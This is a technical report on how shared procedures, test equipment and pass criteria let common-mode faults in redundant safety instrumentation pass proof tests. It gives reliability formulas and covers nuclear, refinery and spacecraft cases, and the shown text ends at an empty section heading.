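# Test procedures that hide common-mode faults in safety instrumentation

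## Redundant channels and the tests they share

Safety instrumentation measures a hazardous process, such as a nuclear reactor or a chemical plant, and brings it to a safe state when a measurement leaves its permitted range. Plants install several redundant copies so that the safety function survives the loss of one. Because the equipment rarely has to act, staff test each copy at intervals to find and repair faults. These measures help only to the extent that the copies fail independently and the tests can reveal their faults. Usually, one crew tests all the copies using the same written procedure and test equipment. A mistake in the procedure, the equipment or the crew's work can therefore leave the same fault in every copy, even though every copy passes its test.

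A nuclear plant replaced both level transmitters on a tank in its chemical and volume control system, which adjusts the amount and chemistry of the water that cools the reactor. The plant did not update the calibration procedure, and afterwards neither transmitter could follow the level correctly. Staff carried out a functional test, but it only simulated draining the tank and could not reveal the fault. *Provision Against Common-cause Failures by Improving Testing* (2022), a study by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, classes the event as a complete failure of the pair and adds that a test with a real draining could have prevented it. The database behind the study is confidential, and the published account does not name the plant or give the date or duration.

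The way such instruments usually work makes it easier to see how two new ones can go wrong together. Most of them measure pressure. Thin pipes called gauge lines connect the transmitter to the bottom and the top of the tank, and the pressure difference Δp between them depends on the height h of the liquid:

Δp = ρgh

where ρ is the density of the liquid and g the acceleration of gravity. Five metres of cold water give about 49 kilopascals, so for a tank five metres high a technician should set the transmitter to send its full-scale signal at 49. Suppose that the technician works from an outdated sheet that puts full scale at 40. The display then shows a full tank at about 4.1 metres, and a low-level alarm meant for 1 metre, a fifth of the scale, comes only when the water has fallen to about 0.8 metres. A second transmitter with settings from the same sheet has exactly the same error, so the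 two displays agree. And a tester who simulates the draining with a falling test pressure, and who takes the expected values from that sheet, will see the alarm come at 8 kilopascals, just as the sheet predicts. (The figures are only an illustration. NEA does not give the size of the error in the real event.)

### Channels, demands and votes

A safety channel is one complete path, from the sensor through the logic to the device that acts, that can carry out a protective function. In an earlier survey of level instruments, NEA (2008) divides the measuring part of this path into gauge lines with their isolation valves, a transmitter or sensor, an indicating instrument, and an electronic limit switch that changes state at a preset level. The signal then goes to the reactor's protection logic, and from there to a pump, a valve or the shutdown rods. The two transmitters were therefore only parts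 of channels, but a channel cannot carry out its protective function if its transmitter does not work.

A demand is a real situation in which the safety function has to act, such as the tank running dry. Tests and false alarms are not demands.

When channels disagree, the system follows a voting rule, fixed in its logic, that sets how many channels must call for action before it acts. Under a "one out of two" rule, either channel can start the protective action alone, while "two out of three" requires any two to agree. In general, a k out of n system still works on demand with n − k silent channels, and it takes k false signals to set it off without cause.

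| Voting rule | Silent channels the system can bear | False signals the system can bear |
|---|---|---|
| One out of two | 1 | 0 |
| Two out of two | 0 | 1 |
| Two out of three | 1 | 1 |

Two-out-of-three voting is popular because it gives some protection against both missed and spurious trips, but every number in the table holds only if the remaining channels are sound. If all three channels have the same wrong setting, none will vote to trip when it should, and adding a fourth with that setting would not help.

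Engineers notice some faults much sooner than others. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, separates safe failures, which can shut the process down when nothing is wrong, from dangerous failures, which can stop the safety system from working when it is needed. A needless shutdown is expensive and engineers respond to it quickly, but a dangerous failure may produce no sign at all. Automatic self-checks in the equipment reveal some dangerous failures. Those that neither the self-checks nor the test in use reveals are hidden faults.

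One event shows how the same fault can go unnoticed at first and later have an obvious effect. In a companion study on plant modifications, NEA describes a plant whose staff installed a new type of transmitter but kept the old damping values, the settings that smooth a fluctuating signal. They had fitted four of six transmitters when the reactor's automatic depressurisation started unnecessarily. The survey of level instruments describes what appears to be the same event in more detail. The plant had converted one redundant train of the system a year earlier, and nobody had noticed anything wrong. It then converted a second train, and the start-up test that followed set off the depressurisation. The third train still had its old instruments. A two-out-of-three vote would produce this pattern, because it ignores one false signal but acts on two, although neither account gives the voting rule.

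The error in that case made the new transmitters trigger action too readily, which is why it was discovered. If it had made them too slow to trigger action, the second conversion would have left the vote with fewer than two working channels, and the start-up might still have gone smoothly.

During normal operation, operators can check the channels by comparing them with each other. This reveals many small drifts, because two displays that should agree do not. NEA found that the level faults that lasted longest had persisted for one of two reasons. Either the redundant instruments shared a calibration error, so comparing them showed no difference, or the level never reached the trigger value while the plant was producing power, so no one had a chance to see whether the switch worked.

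### What a proof test consists of

People notice most faults in a control system that runs all day because the process it controls goes visibly wrong. Standby equipment has no output that would show a fault, so the chance that it contains an undetected dangerous failure grows with time, as HSE explains, until someone finds and repairs the failure. Engineers judge such systems by their probability of failure on demand, which is the chance, averaged over time, that the system will not work when needed. Standby equipment therefore needs proof tests, which Green (2016), in *Proof testing*, defines as periodic tests to detect dangerous hidden failures in safety-related systems. Nuclear plants call them surveillance tests.

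To test a level channel, the tester typically first closes the valves in the gauge lines, which isolates the transmitter from the tank, and puts the channel into bypass so that the test does not shut the plant down. The channel cannot respond to a demand until the bypass is removed, so a one-out-of-two system runs on a single channel during the test, which is one reason not to test both at once. The tester then applies a known pressure with a hand pump, or substitutes an electrical signal for the transmitter's own, and checks whether the channel's output matches a reference instrument within a tolerance. If it does not, the tester usually adjusts the transmitter until it does. Finally, the tester opens the valves, disconnects the test leads and removes the bypass.

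Each of these steps depends on something outside the channel. The comparison requires an accurate reference, and the restoration requires a complete list of things to put back.

A test also covers only the equipment downstream of the point where the stimulus enters. Applying pressure with a hand pump at the transmitter leaves the gauge lines untested, and feeding in an electrical signal behind the transmitter leaves the transmitter untested too. According to NEA, plants often test only parts of a level measurement at short intervals, usually the transmitters, and do not test the whole measurement over all the relevant levels. There are good reasons not to reproduce the real condition in some tests. Those HSE lists include components that a test would destroy, such as canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, equipment that staff cannot test in the usual way while the process is running,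 and tests that would expose workers to dangerous pressure or toxic material. Draining a tank at a nuclear plant to test a level reading is also a substantial undertaking.

Proof tests are still useful. Most of the level faults in NEA's survey were small transmitter drifts, and tests or conflicting displays typically revealed them before they compromised a safety function.

### Common cause and common mode

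A common-cause failure occurs when two or more components fail at or near the same time because of a shared cause. Garcia's *Nuclear Energy Agency's Consensus Position on the Common Cause Failure* takes a similar definition from the International Atomic Energy Agency's glossary and notes that common-cause failure includes common-mode failure, in which the components also fail in the same way. People often use the two terms as synonyms.

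If the ventilation fails in a room full of instruments, the heat might make one channel's power supply cut out, so that its signal drops to zero, while another channel's signal drifts slowly upwards. This is a common-cause failure, because one cause has disabled both channels. The channels have failed differently, so an operator who looks at the two displays will see at once that something is wrong. The replaced level transmitters, by contrast, had a common-mode fault, which is the same fault with the same effect in several redundant channels. Their calibration was wrong in the same way, so their readings agreed and comparing them could not reveal the fault.

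This report deliberately uses "fault" rather than "failure". In the usage that Garcia follows, a fault is a defect in a component, and a failure is the loss of the component's ability to function within its acceptance criteria. An error may lead to a fault, and a fault to a failure. In the plant with the replaced transmitters, the error was not updating a document, and the fault was the resulting calibration. A common-mode fault can thus exist for years before a demand turns it into an accident. The records use the terms less strictly. NEA counts as a common-cause failure any event in which a shared cause leaves two or more components faulty at the same time, even if no demand occurs, so the pair of transmitters counts as both a common-mode fault and a common-cause failure.

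Common-cause failures are so rare that countries have to pool their experience of them. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,197 events in the shared database. These failures can still dominate the risk where redundancy has made other failures even rarer. The NRC, the nuclear regulator of the United States, regards redundancy as a safety margin that common-cause failures can degrade. In a 1992 evaluation, its staff roughly estimated the effect by setting every common-cause term to zero in risk studies of five plants. The average estimated frequency of damage to the reactor core fell by about a third, with reductions at individual plants ranging from 12 to 59 per cent. The calculation covers all shared causes, not only testing, but the staff also described testing as a potentially important cause of common-cause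 failures where it does not reflect what a true demand requires of the equipment.

### What the channels share in a test

One cause can affect several channels only if something links them. This link is called a coupling factor. Some coupling factors are physical and familiar, such as a common room, power supply or model of transmitter, and designers address them with walls, separate cables and instruments from different makers. Testing also links the channels, and walls don't remove that link because the same crew tests the channels in each room with the same written procedure and the same gauge.

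The test setup is everything a test relies on besides the item under test: the procedure, stimulus, reference instrument, software, people and pass criteria. Redundant channels can share four things in this setup, and NEA has examples that fit each.

Tests of redundant channels can share the text of a procedure, as in the earlier example of the calibration procedure that nobody updated. They can also share a test instrument. At one plant, the equipment for testing the steam generators' safety valves contained a wrong scaling factor, and staff who relied on it set the valves to open at too low a pressure. They found the error only when new equipment with a different method replaced the old. The tests can also share a technician, and one who has misunderstood a step is likely to misunderstand it in every channel. In one event, confusion between units of pressure left relief valves with settings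 outside the operating specification. Finally, the tests can share a pass criterion, the value that separates a pass from a failure. Relief valves at another plant took longer to open than the plant's technical specifications allowed, but the test procedure did not include that requirement, so even a careful crew with an accurate stopwatch would have passed them.

NEA's own coding scheme is slightly different. Its coupling factors include a shared maintenance or test procedure, shared staff and a shared schedule. A wrongly specified calibration setting falls under procedure, and the test instrument has no separate coupling code.

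The same reasoning applies to a fleet, which is a set of many units of one design that share procedures, software or maintenance. A fault is fleet-wide when one procedure has introduced it into all of them. Redundancy inside each unit then gives no protection against the fault, and a neighbouring unit's good record does not show that a unit is free of it. NEA describes a cleaning procedure for emergency feedwater pumps that included installing filters at the pump intakes but not removing them afterwards. The filters stayed on all three pumps, and the same thing happened at three units on the site. Periodic tests showed no loss of performance because the pumps ran on clean demineralised water. In an emergency they might have had to draw raw water, which would have clogged the filters.

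Contractors can spread a fault even more widely. In its study of plant modifications, NEA reports that a manufacturer's staff failed to follow the specification and, across a fleet of plants, used a grease that was not qualified for accident temperatures. An unplanned check revealed the error.

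## What a passed test proves

Much of the faulty equipment described so far had passed its periodic tests. Yet the usual reliability formulas assume that a channel is as good as new after every test. This is a fair approximation for random failures that the next test reveals, but it can be badly wrong for faults that the test cannot reveal.

### One channel between two tests

The calculation needs two quantities. The failure rate λ is the number of dangerous failures per hour that the channel's self-checks do not detect. The test interval τ is the time from one proof test to the next.

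Suppose that the channel works immediately after a test and that failures arrive at a constant rate. The probability that it has failed by time t after the test is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt

as long as λt is small. This probability climbs in an almost straight line until the next test, when staff repair whatever they find and it drops back to zero. A demand can come at any moment, so the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average height of that line:

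PFD = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2

The chance of a failure during the interval is λτ, and such a failure lasts for half the interval on average before the test finds it.

With λ = 2×10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test (τ = 8,760 hours), λτ is 0.0175 and the PFD is about 8.8×10⁻³, or one failure in 114 demands. On average, the channel is out of action for 77 hours a year without anyone knowing.

That failure rate is realistic for a level transmitter. Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke (2021), in the SINTEF research institute's *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment*, give 1.9 dangerous undetected failures per million hours, based mainly on experience in the Norwegian oil and gas industry. The rate is also quite uncertain. SINTEF's earlier *Reliability Data for Safety Instrumented Systems* (2010) put it at 0.6 for displacement-type level transmitters, and warned that manufacturers' own figures are often at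 least ten times lower than those in general handbooks. The PFD is proportional to λ, so an error in the rate causes the same percentage error in the PFD.

At such rates a pass is the normal outcome. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, use the same λ and τ and find that a channel passes about 56 yearly tests, on average, before it fails one. A decade of passes is therefore what we would expect from a sound channel, but a channel with a hidden fault would produce the same record.

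### Two channels with some failures in common

A one-out-of-two pair fails only when both channels have failed. If they fail independently, the probability that both have failed at time t is (λt)², and its average over the interval is (λτ)²/3. The divisor is three because, when both channels fail within the interval, on average only a third of it remains after the second failure. In the example, the average is 1.0×10⁻⁴, 86 times lower than for one channel.

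Real pairs do not do so well, because some causes disable both channels at once. The simplest correction introduces a fraction β, the share of a channel's failures that also strike its partner. An analyst treats these shared failures as if they came from one extra component with failure rate βλ, whose failure disables the pair, and leaves each channel with an independent rate of (1 − β)λ. The result is

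PFD ≈ βλτ/2 + ((1 − β)λτ)²/3

With β = 5%, the shared failures contribute 4.4×10⁻⁴ and the independent ones 0.9×10⁻⁴, for a total of about 5.3×10⁻⁴. Shared failures make up more than four-fifths of the total, although only one failure in twenty is shared. Two channels are now better than one by a factor of about 17 instead of 86.

IEC 61508, the international standard for such systems, has a longer formula that includes repair times and the failures that self-checks detect. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) sets it out. Without these additions, the part for independent failures is 2((1 − β)λ)² multiplied by two average downtimes. Lundteigen and Rausand's *PFD formulas in IEC 61508* gives these downtimes as τ/2 after the first failure and τ/3 after the second, so the product equals the expression above.

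Adding channels does little to reduce the shared part. With a third channel under one-out-of-three voting, independent failures add almost nothing to the sum, but the shared 4.4×10⁻⁴ remains. The PDS method, which SINTEF developed and the Norwegian petroleum industry widely uses, halves this shared term to 2.2×10⁻⁴. Lundteigen (2016) explains in *On industrial practices and use of the PDS method* that the method assumes a cause that has disabled two channels will disable a third only half the time. That assumption may suit vibration or heat, but it does not suit a wrong value on a calibration sheet, which reaches every channel that staff set from the sheet.

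Analysts estimate β from recorded events. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) gives a general estimate, from American nuclear data, that about 2 per cent of failure events in a pair of components disable both. Each of those events accounts for two failed components, so about 4 per cent of component failures are shared, close to the 5 per cent used here. When the cause is extreme environmental stress, about 22 per cent of failure events disable both components, so an average over all causes can be far too low for a particular cause.

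The same data are a poor guide to wrong settings. Setpoints outside their tolerance account for 53 of the 164 common-cause events recorded from 2006 to 2020, yet analysts left this type of failure out when they developed the prior distributions behind such estimates. Wishart and colleagues suggest removing these events from the database, arguing that they are departures from a specified limit and not losses of function. Excluding them is reasonable when the drift is small, but an estimate that leaves them out cannot show how often a bad procedure puts both channels seriously out of adjustment.

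### Adding the faults that a test misses

Both formulas assume that the test finds every failure. One way to relax this is to use the test coverage C, the share of dangerous faults that the test is able to reveal. Staff find the covered failures at the next proof test, after an interval τ. The others remain until a complete test, which comes after a longer interval T. Ottermo and colleagues give the formula for a single channel:

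PFD ≈ C·λτ/2 + (1 − C)·λT/2

With 95 per cent coverage, a yearly test and a complete test every ten years, the covered failures contribute 8.3×10⁻³ and the missed ones 4.4×10⁻³. The total is about 1.3×10⁻², and a third of it comes from the 5 per cent of failures that the yearly test misses. Without complete tests, T becomes the working life of the equipment, and over thirty years the missed failures contribute more than the covered ones.

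For a pair, an analyst also has to decide how many of the missed failures are shared. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) gives these "residual" failures a separate common-cause factor. The pair in the example has a PFD of about 8×10⁻⁴ if 5 per cent of the residual failures are shared, the same proportion as for other failures, but about 4.9×10⁻³, six times higher, if all of them are.

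Faults that a test misses in both channels may be independent or common. If a test bypasses the gauge lines, it can't detect a blocked line in either channel. Sediment may still block one line years before the other, and the failures are then independent even though the test has the same gap for both channels. A wrong calibration value is a common fault because the same document puts it into both channels and hides it from the test.

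The coverage formula also assumes that faults accumulate with time. A calibration sheet does not become more wrong with each hour of operation, however, and some faults are present from the first day. For these the PDS method has a separate term. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, define a test-independent failure as one that neither the functional test nor the automatic self-checks detect, so that only a real demand exposes it. The method adds its probability, P_TIF, to the ordinary PFD to obtain what it calls the critical safety unavailability:

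CSU = PFD + P_TIF

A gas detector can pass a test in which staff feed gas into its housing through a special port, even if the main ports, through which gas would enter in a leak, are blocked. Similarly, a valve can close in every routine test but lack the force to close against the high pressure of a real emergency.

Some faults could be modelled either as a fixed probability or as a term that depends on the test interval. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, advise asking whether regular testing affects the fault at all. A fire detector installed in the wrong place may be just as likely to miss a fire whether staff test it weekly or once a decade, so a fixed probability suits this fault better.

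IEC 61508 requires figures only for random hardware failures, and engineers disagree about whether faults of design and procedure should be assigned probabilities. Hauge and colleagues include these faults because leaving them out can greatly overstate how well the equipment will perform in operation. Their probabilities are hard to find because handbook failure rates come largely from maintenance notifications and work orders, and a hidden fault generates neither until something else reveals it. PDS users usually set P_TIF at 5×10⁻⁴ for a single component, and Lundteigen describes the measure as pragmatic and without much theoretical foundation.

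### Why more frequent tests barely help

The table compares yearly and half-yearly tests, assuming a 0.5 per cent chance that a fault the test cannot detect disables both channels of the pair. This illustrative figure is ten times the usual PDS value for one component.

| Arrangement | PFD with yearly tests | PFD with half-yearly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel, test finds everything | 8.8×10⁻³ | 4.4×10⁻³ |
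| Pair, test finds everything | 5.3×10⁻⁴ | 2.4×10⁻⁴ |
| Pair with a 0.5% chance of a shared hidden fault | 5.5×10⁻³ | 5.2×10⁻³ |

Doubling the number of tests cuts the pair's PFD by more than half if the tests find every fault, but by only 5 per cent if the hidden fault is possible. In that case, even hourly tests could not bring the PFD below 5×10⁻³. The hidden fault also removes most of the benefit of the second channel. A single channel with the same 0.5 per cent chance of a hidden fault would have a PFD of about 1.4×10⁻², only two and a half times that of the pair.

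Judged by its PFD alone, the pair drops from safety integrity level 3 to level 2 with this change, although its components are the same and it passes the same tests. IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four of these levels, and level 4 is the strictest. In Lundteigen's summary, level 3 requires a PFD between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, and level 2 requires one between 10⁻³ and 10⁻².

The result depends heavily on whether the fault is assumed to be shared. If the usual PDS value of 5×10⁻⁴ is used instead, applying the 5 per cent share to it adds 2.5×10⁻⁵ to the pair's figure, which hardly matters. Assuming that such a fault always disables both channels adds the full 5×10⁻⁴, which nearly doubles the figure and puts the pair just outside level 3. The test records cannot be used to tell which assumption is right, because the channels pass in either case.

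Experience from nuclear plants fits this arithmetic. In its study of testing, NEA traced none of the common-cause events to tests that were too far apart. This is partly because the study looked for events that the normal tests could not detect. The finding still confirms that the remedy for such events is a change in what staff test and how, and seldom more frequent testing.

### What a second pass adds

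A passed test is also a piece of evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its weight. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the channel has a dangerous fault. If a sound channel always passes and the test reveals a fault with probability C, then

P(fault | pass) = p(1 − C) / (p(1 − C) + 1 − p)

If a fault has probability p = 1% before the test, and the test detects C = 95% of faults, one pass lowers that probability to about 0.05%. A pass is therefore strong evidence against a fault, and engineers are right to put some trust in a good test.

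Applying the rule again after a second pass brings the probability down to 0.0025 per cent, but this is correct only if the second run has a 95 per cent chance of revealing a fault that the first run missed. Some faults behave like this. A relay may stick on some operations and not on others, or a technician may overlook a flickering lamp one day and notice it the next.

Coverage usually means the share of possible faults that a test can detect. A test that misses a given fault today will miss it again tomorrow for the same reason. If a test cannot detect 5 per cent of possible faults, the first pass rules out the other 95 per cent and repeating the test rules out no more.

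The table gives the remaining probability of a fault under these two assumptions and under a mixture of them. In the mixture, the test cannot reveal 2 per cent of faults, and each run has about a 97 per cent chance of revealing any of the others, so overall coverage on the first run is again 95 per cent. No new faults arise between the runs.

| Passes in a row | Fresh chance on every run | 2% of faults out of reach | 5% of faults out of reach |
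|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 0.0025% | 0.021% | 0.05% |
| 10 | practically 0 | 0.020% | 0.05% |

The three columns are identical after a single pass, so a coverage figure of 95 per cent is not enough to judge the value of repeating the test. That also depends on why the test misses certain faults.

In the coverage formula with two intervals, failures missed by the ordinary test remain until the complete test, which makes sense only if the ordinary test will never find them. If each yearly test had an independent 95 per cent chance of finding a given failure, most of the missed failures would be found a year later, and the single channel's PFD would be about 9.7×10⁻³ instead of 1.3×10⁻². An analyst who uses this formula for the reliability figure and then cites ten passes in a row as ten separate pieces of evidence is making incompatible assumptions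 about the same test.

A test that takes its expected values from the outdated calibration sheet cannot reveal the wrong setting, so its coverage C of this fault is zero. With C = 0, Bayes' rule leaves the probability of the fault at its prior value, p. Someone who thought before the test that there was a 1 per cent chance of a wrong sheet should still think so afterwards, whether the channel has passed once or fifty times.

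A pass on the other channel gives no further evidence against this fault, because the tester checks both channels against the same sheet. A second crew would probably notice a lamp that the first crew overlooked, but would not help if both crews worked from the wrong sheet. A test of a different design may reveal faults that the first one misses.

Routine tests are still worth repeating because a channel that passed last year may have failed since. Each new pass limits how long an ordinary failure can have lasted, which is the benefit that λτ/2 measures. But it adds no evidence about faults that the test could not reveal the first time.

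### Two fleets with the same average

The difference between separate and shared faults matters more when many units use the same procedure. Suppose there are two fleets of 1,000 units, each unit protected by a pair of channels like the one above. Every unit in both fleets has a 0.5 per cent chance of a hidden fault that disables its pair, so every unit has the same PFD of 5.5×10⁻³.

In one fleet, the hidden faults come from local mistakes, such as a technician setting both channels of one unit wrongly, and the units are independent of each other. About five units will have the fault at any time. The number varies a little by chance, and the probability that none has it is less than 1 per cent. In the other fleet, every unit follows one central procedure. There is a 0.5 per cent chance that the procedure is wrong and all 1,000 units have the fault, and a 99.5 per cent chance that none has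 it.

Both fleets average five faulty units, so an analyst who reports only the average failure probability will give the same figure for both. The test records will not distinguish them either. Each fleet will have about 35 failed tests a year from ordinary component failures (2,000 channels times a λτ of 0.0175) and none from the hidden fault, whether five units have it or all of them do.

The two fleets perform differently under real demands. Suppose each fleet gets about a hundred demands a year, each on one random unit. In the fleet with independent faults, a fault will defeat a safety function about once every two years, so the operators will learn roughly how common such faults are. In the fleet with the central procedure, the operators will most probably see no such failures. But if the procedure is wrong, the safety function will fail on the first demand and on every later one until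 someone corrects the procedure.

The danger is greatest when many units face a demand together, as they might after an earthquake or a disturbance on a shared power grid. Suppose one event places a demand on 100 units. If faults are independent, the chance that the hidden fault defeats ten or more units is about one in ten billion. With the shared procedure, the chance is one in 200, and in that case all 100 fail. A regulator who cares about the worst event as well as the average one needs to know whether a fleet's faults are independent or linked by a shared procedure, which the PFD of a single unit does not show.

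One advantage of a shared fault is that a single discovery exposes it everywhere. If engineers drain the tank at one unit and the alarm sounds at the right level, they have good reason to trust the central calibration value at the other 999. In the fleet with independent faults, the same check gives them reason to trust only the unit they tested. NEA found that reports from other units and from earlier, similar events had helped plants discover latent faults in time, even where ordinary tests did not reveal them.

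## Tests that miss a fault already present

The cases below show four reasons why a test can miss a fault. Partial tests may together leave part of a channel untested, or the test conditions may be milder than those of a real demand. The tester may also trigger the equipment in a way that bypasses the faulty part, or use a test setup that is itself faulty. Testing can also create faults, but every fault in these cases was present before the test began.

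### Gaps between partial tests

Staff seldom test a whole safety channel at once. Lochbaum (2014), in *Post-installation and Post-maintenance Testing*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives the example of the standby liquid control system in a boiling water reactor. If the control rods fail to stop the chain reaction, this system pumps a boron solution into the reactor. To test a pump without sending boron there, workers rearrange the valves so the pump draws water from a small test tank and returns it there. In separate tests, they check the circuit that starts the pump, and then the explosive valves that open the way to the reactor. All these tests may succeed even though the complete sequence would fail.

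Suppose a pump's start signal passes through ten components in a row. Instrument technicians apply a signal to the first and read it after the fifth. Electricians then apply a signal to the sixth and watch the pump start. Every component has passed a test, but nobody has tested the wire between the fifth and the sixth. If that wire is broken, the pump will not start on a real demand. Engineers prevent this by overlapping the tests, for example by having the electricians apply their signal ahead of the fifth component, so that their test also covers that component and the wire after it.

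Overlapping tests alone are not enough to reveal every fault in a circuit with parallel paths, any one of which can start the equipment. The table shows what a tester would see with two such paths, A and B.

| State of the circuit | Tester triggers A and B together | Tester triggers A alone | Tester triggers B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both paths sound | Starts | Starts | Starts |
| Path A broken | Starts | No start | Starts |
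| Path B broken | Starts | Starts | No start |
| Both paths broken | No start | No start | No start |

A tester who always triggers both paths together won't notice a fault until both have failed. The plant could run for years on one working path without its staff knowing.

The NRC's *Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits* (1996), better known as Generic Letter 96-01, describes both kinds of gap at Fermi 2, an American nuclear plant. On 15 July 1994, during a routine review, the plant's owner found that its procedures did not cover all the logic that starts the residual heat removal pumps. One procedure covered the electrical equipment and another covered the instrumentation, but neither included the conductors that join the two. The procedures also did not check that the circuit breaker would stay open when the supply voltage was too low.

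In September the owner found that staff were not separately testing the different paths by which the emergency cooling logic could start a diesel generator. The test of a cooling-water system had a similar problem. That system could start either on a signal from the load sequencer, which connects equipment to the power supply in stages, or on low pressure in another system, and the test did not distinguish between the two. Some pass criteria allowed performance outside the limits in the plant's technical specifications. By November the owner had found more deficiencies, including some in tests of the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down.

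The part of a circuit that a test misses is not necessarily broken. In most of the cases the NRC had documented at various plants, the circuits worked properly when staff tested them as required. The NRC thought the incomplete tests had probably left out only very small parts of the circuits. It also acknowledged that it knew of no case in which such a gap had made a safety system unavailable during an event that required it.

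The NRC asked all American plants to compare their circuit drawings with their test procedures, including parallel paths, interlocks and bypasses, and to fill any gaps. It had issued five notices about such problems between 1988 and 1993 and another in 1995, but similar events continued. Broken components could go unnoticed for long periods, and risk studies showed that unavailability of the reactor protection system was a dominant contributor to the risk of core damage. If an automatic start failed, operators would have to start the equipment by hand, with more opportunity for error. The accident analyses behind the plants' licences also relied on the plants meeting the test requirements.

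The lack of known failures is weaker evidence than it may seem, because real demands are rare. Suppose that 100 reactors each had one demand a year on such circuits for eight years, and that none of the 800 demands failed. At 95 per cent confidence, this record would still be compatible with a failure probability of about 0.4 per cent per demand. That is several times the 5.3×10⁻⁴ calculated earlier for a pair of channels whose tests find every fault. (The number of demands is only an illustration.)

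The NRC estimated that collecting the information and replying to the letter would take about 2,000 hours per response. *Proposed Final Generic Letter, "Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits"* (Seale, 1995) reports that the regulator's advisory committee on reactor safety agreed the problem needed comprehensive treatment, but preferred to handle it through existing inspection programmes rather than the letter. Two members dissented and supported the letter.

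### Conditions milder than the demand

A test can cover every part of a channel and still demand too little of it. Valves that close against a flow are a good example. The pressure difference across the valve presses its disc against the seat, and the motor has to overcome the resulting friction. For a common type, the gate valve, the thrust needed is roughly

F ≈ μAΔp + F₀

where μ is the coefficient of friction, A the area of the disc, Δp the pressure difference across it, and F₀ the drag that is present even without pressure. Suppose that the disc is 20 centimetres across, F₀ is 5 kilonewtons and the motor can deliver 90. The designer assumed a friction coefficient of 0.3, but the true value is 0.5.

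| Pressure difference | Thrust needed if μ = 0.3 | Thrust needed if μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 kN | 5 kN |
| 1 megapascal | 14 kN | 21 kN |
| 7 megapascals | 71 kN | 115 kN |

The motor is strong enough in every case except the last. A valve with the higher friction will close in every test at low pressure, then stall in an emergency at 7 megapascals. A tester cannot detect this fault by checking only whether the valve closes, but could notice it by also measuring the thrust at 1 megapascal, which would be 50% higher than it should be.

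NEA describes an event of this kind, in which a motor-operated valve failed because the friction at its disc was higher than expected. The same problem reduced the safety margin of other valves. The plant had not made sure that the valves could work against the pressure difference in an emergency, which is higher than in normal operation. NEA notes that the plant could not create these conditions in an on-site test, but that a laboratory test could have prevented the event. In Generic Letter 89-10, issued in 1989, the American regulator had already asked plants to test safety-related motor-operated valves at their design pressure and flow where practicable.

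A test can also be too easy because ordinary power is available. During a modification at another plant in NEA's study, staff connected all three level transmitters of the pressuriser, the vessel that controls the pressure of the reactor's coolant, to the wrong power supply. The design required an uninterrupted supply. The transmitters work equally well on either supply while ordinary power is available, so a test under normal conditions would not reveal the error. In an emergency, all three would have failed. NEA classes the event as a complete common-cause failure.

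A battery that can carry one load for an hour may not be able to carry a larger one. An audit at one plant found that the battery system had too little capacity for some operating modes, namely certain system tests during power operation. According to NEA, the shortfall had gone undetected for over 24 years because the plant had never run a test that could reveal it. The auditors found it by comparing the battery's capacity with what each mode required.

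A more demanding test sometimes finds a fault that easier tests have missed for years. Two pumps at another plant had the same fault: their leak-off valves were set incorrectly and sent part of the water back around a recirculation loop. The settings had been wrong for 14 years when a full-scope test showed that the pumps could not reach their maximum design flow at times of high demand. Staff then added a routine check of the valve settings to the test procedure.

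A reading can also look right because nothing changes during the test. One plant's procedures did not tell staff to raise and lower the reactor's water level after calibrating the instruments. When the level is steady, a frozen display can show the same correct value as a working one, so the tester has to change the level to tell them apart.

### A stimulus that bypasses the faulty part

To avoid creating a real hazard, testers often use a substitute for the condition that the equipment should detect. This works only if the substitute acts through the same parts as the real condition. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) gives a simple example from an earlier investigation of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. During a start-up, liquid hydrocarbon overfilled a process unit and its relief system. A high-level alarm on the relief system's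 drum should have warned the operator, but it did not sound. Later tests revealed a defect in the float that had probably kept the alarm from working.

Technicians had tested this alarm every six months, typically by pushing the float up with a metal rod. In real use, liquid has to lift the float. Because the rod lifted it during the test, the alarm could sound even if the float would not rise in liquid. The manufacturer recommended raising the liquid level in the float's chamber, which would have tested the float as well as the switch and the alarm. The site had no written procedure for testing this alarm, so the technicians relied on habit.

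A test with a substitute can also miss a sensor in the wrong position. Suppose technicians have mounted a level sensor too high in a sump, a low point where water collects. If a tester feeds a signal into the sensor, a correct response shows that the electronics work, but not at what water level the sensor would respond, because that depends on its position. Only testing with water, or measuring the sensor's position against the design, can reveal the mounting error.

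A sensor's orientation can be wrong in the same way, as it was on Genesis, a spacecraft that collected solar wind particles. When its capsule returned to Earth on 8 September 2004, switches inside should have closed as the atmosphere slowed it, triggering the release of the parachutes. No parachute opened, and the capsule crashed in the Utah desert. NASA's *Genesis Mishap Investigation Board Report* identifies the direct cause as a design error that placed the acceleration switches upside down, so they could not sense the deceleration.

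Because the error was in the design, a spare switch built to the same drawing would have had the same fault. An electrical check can show that such a switch is connected and that the circuit responds when it closes, but not which direction of acceleration will close it. A centrifuge could have supplied a real acceleration, but the project dropped its centrifuge test. Even that test would have missed the fault if technicians had used the faulty drawing to decide which way to mount the unit, because the switches would have closed as expected. To catch the fault, they would have had to work out the direction from the capsule's path through the atmosphere.

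NASA's investigators found that the design review, the verification process and a separate "Red Team" review had all missed the error. Managers and reviewers believed that the circuit came from an earlier spacecraft and so needed less scrutiny. The investigators also criticised the project for not treating the switches as sensors. This affects the choice of test because an engineer can test a switch by checking that it opens and closes, but must also test a sensor with the quantity it is supposed to sense.

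### A test setup with its own fault

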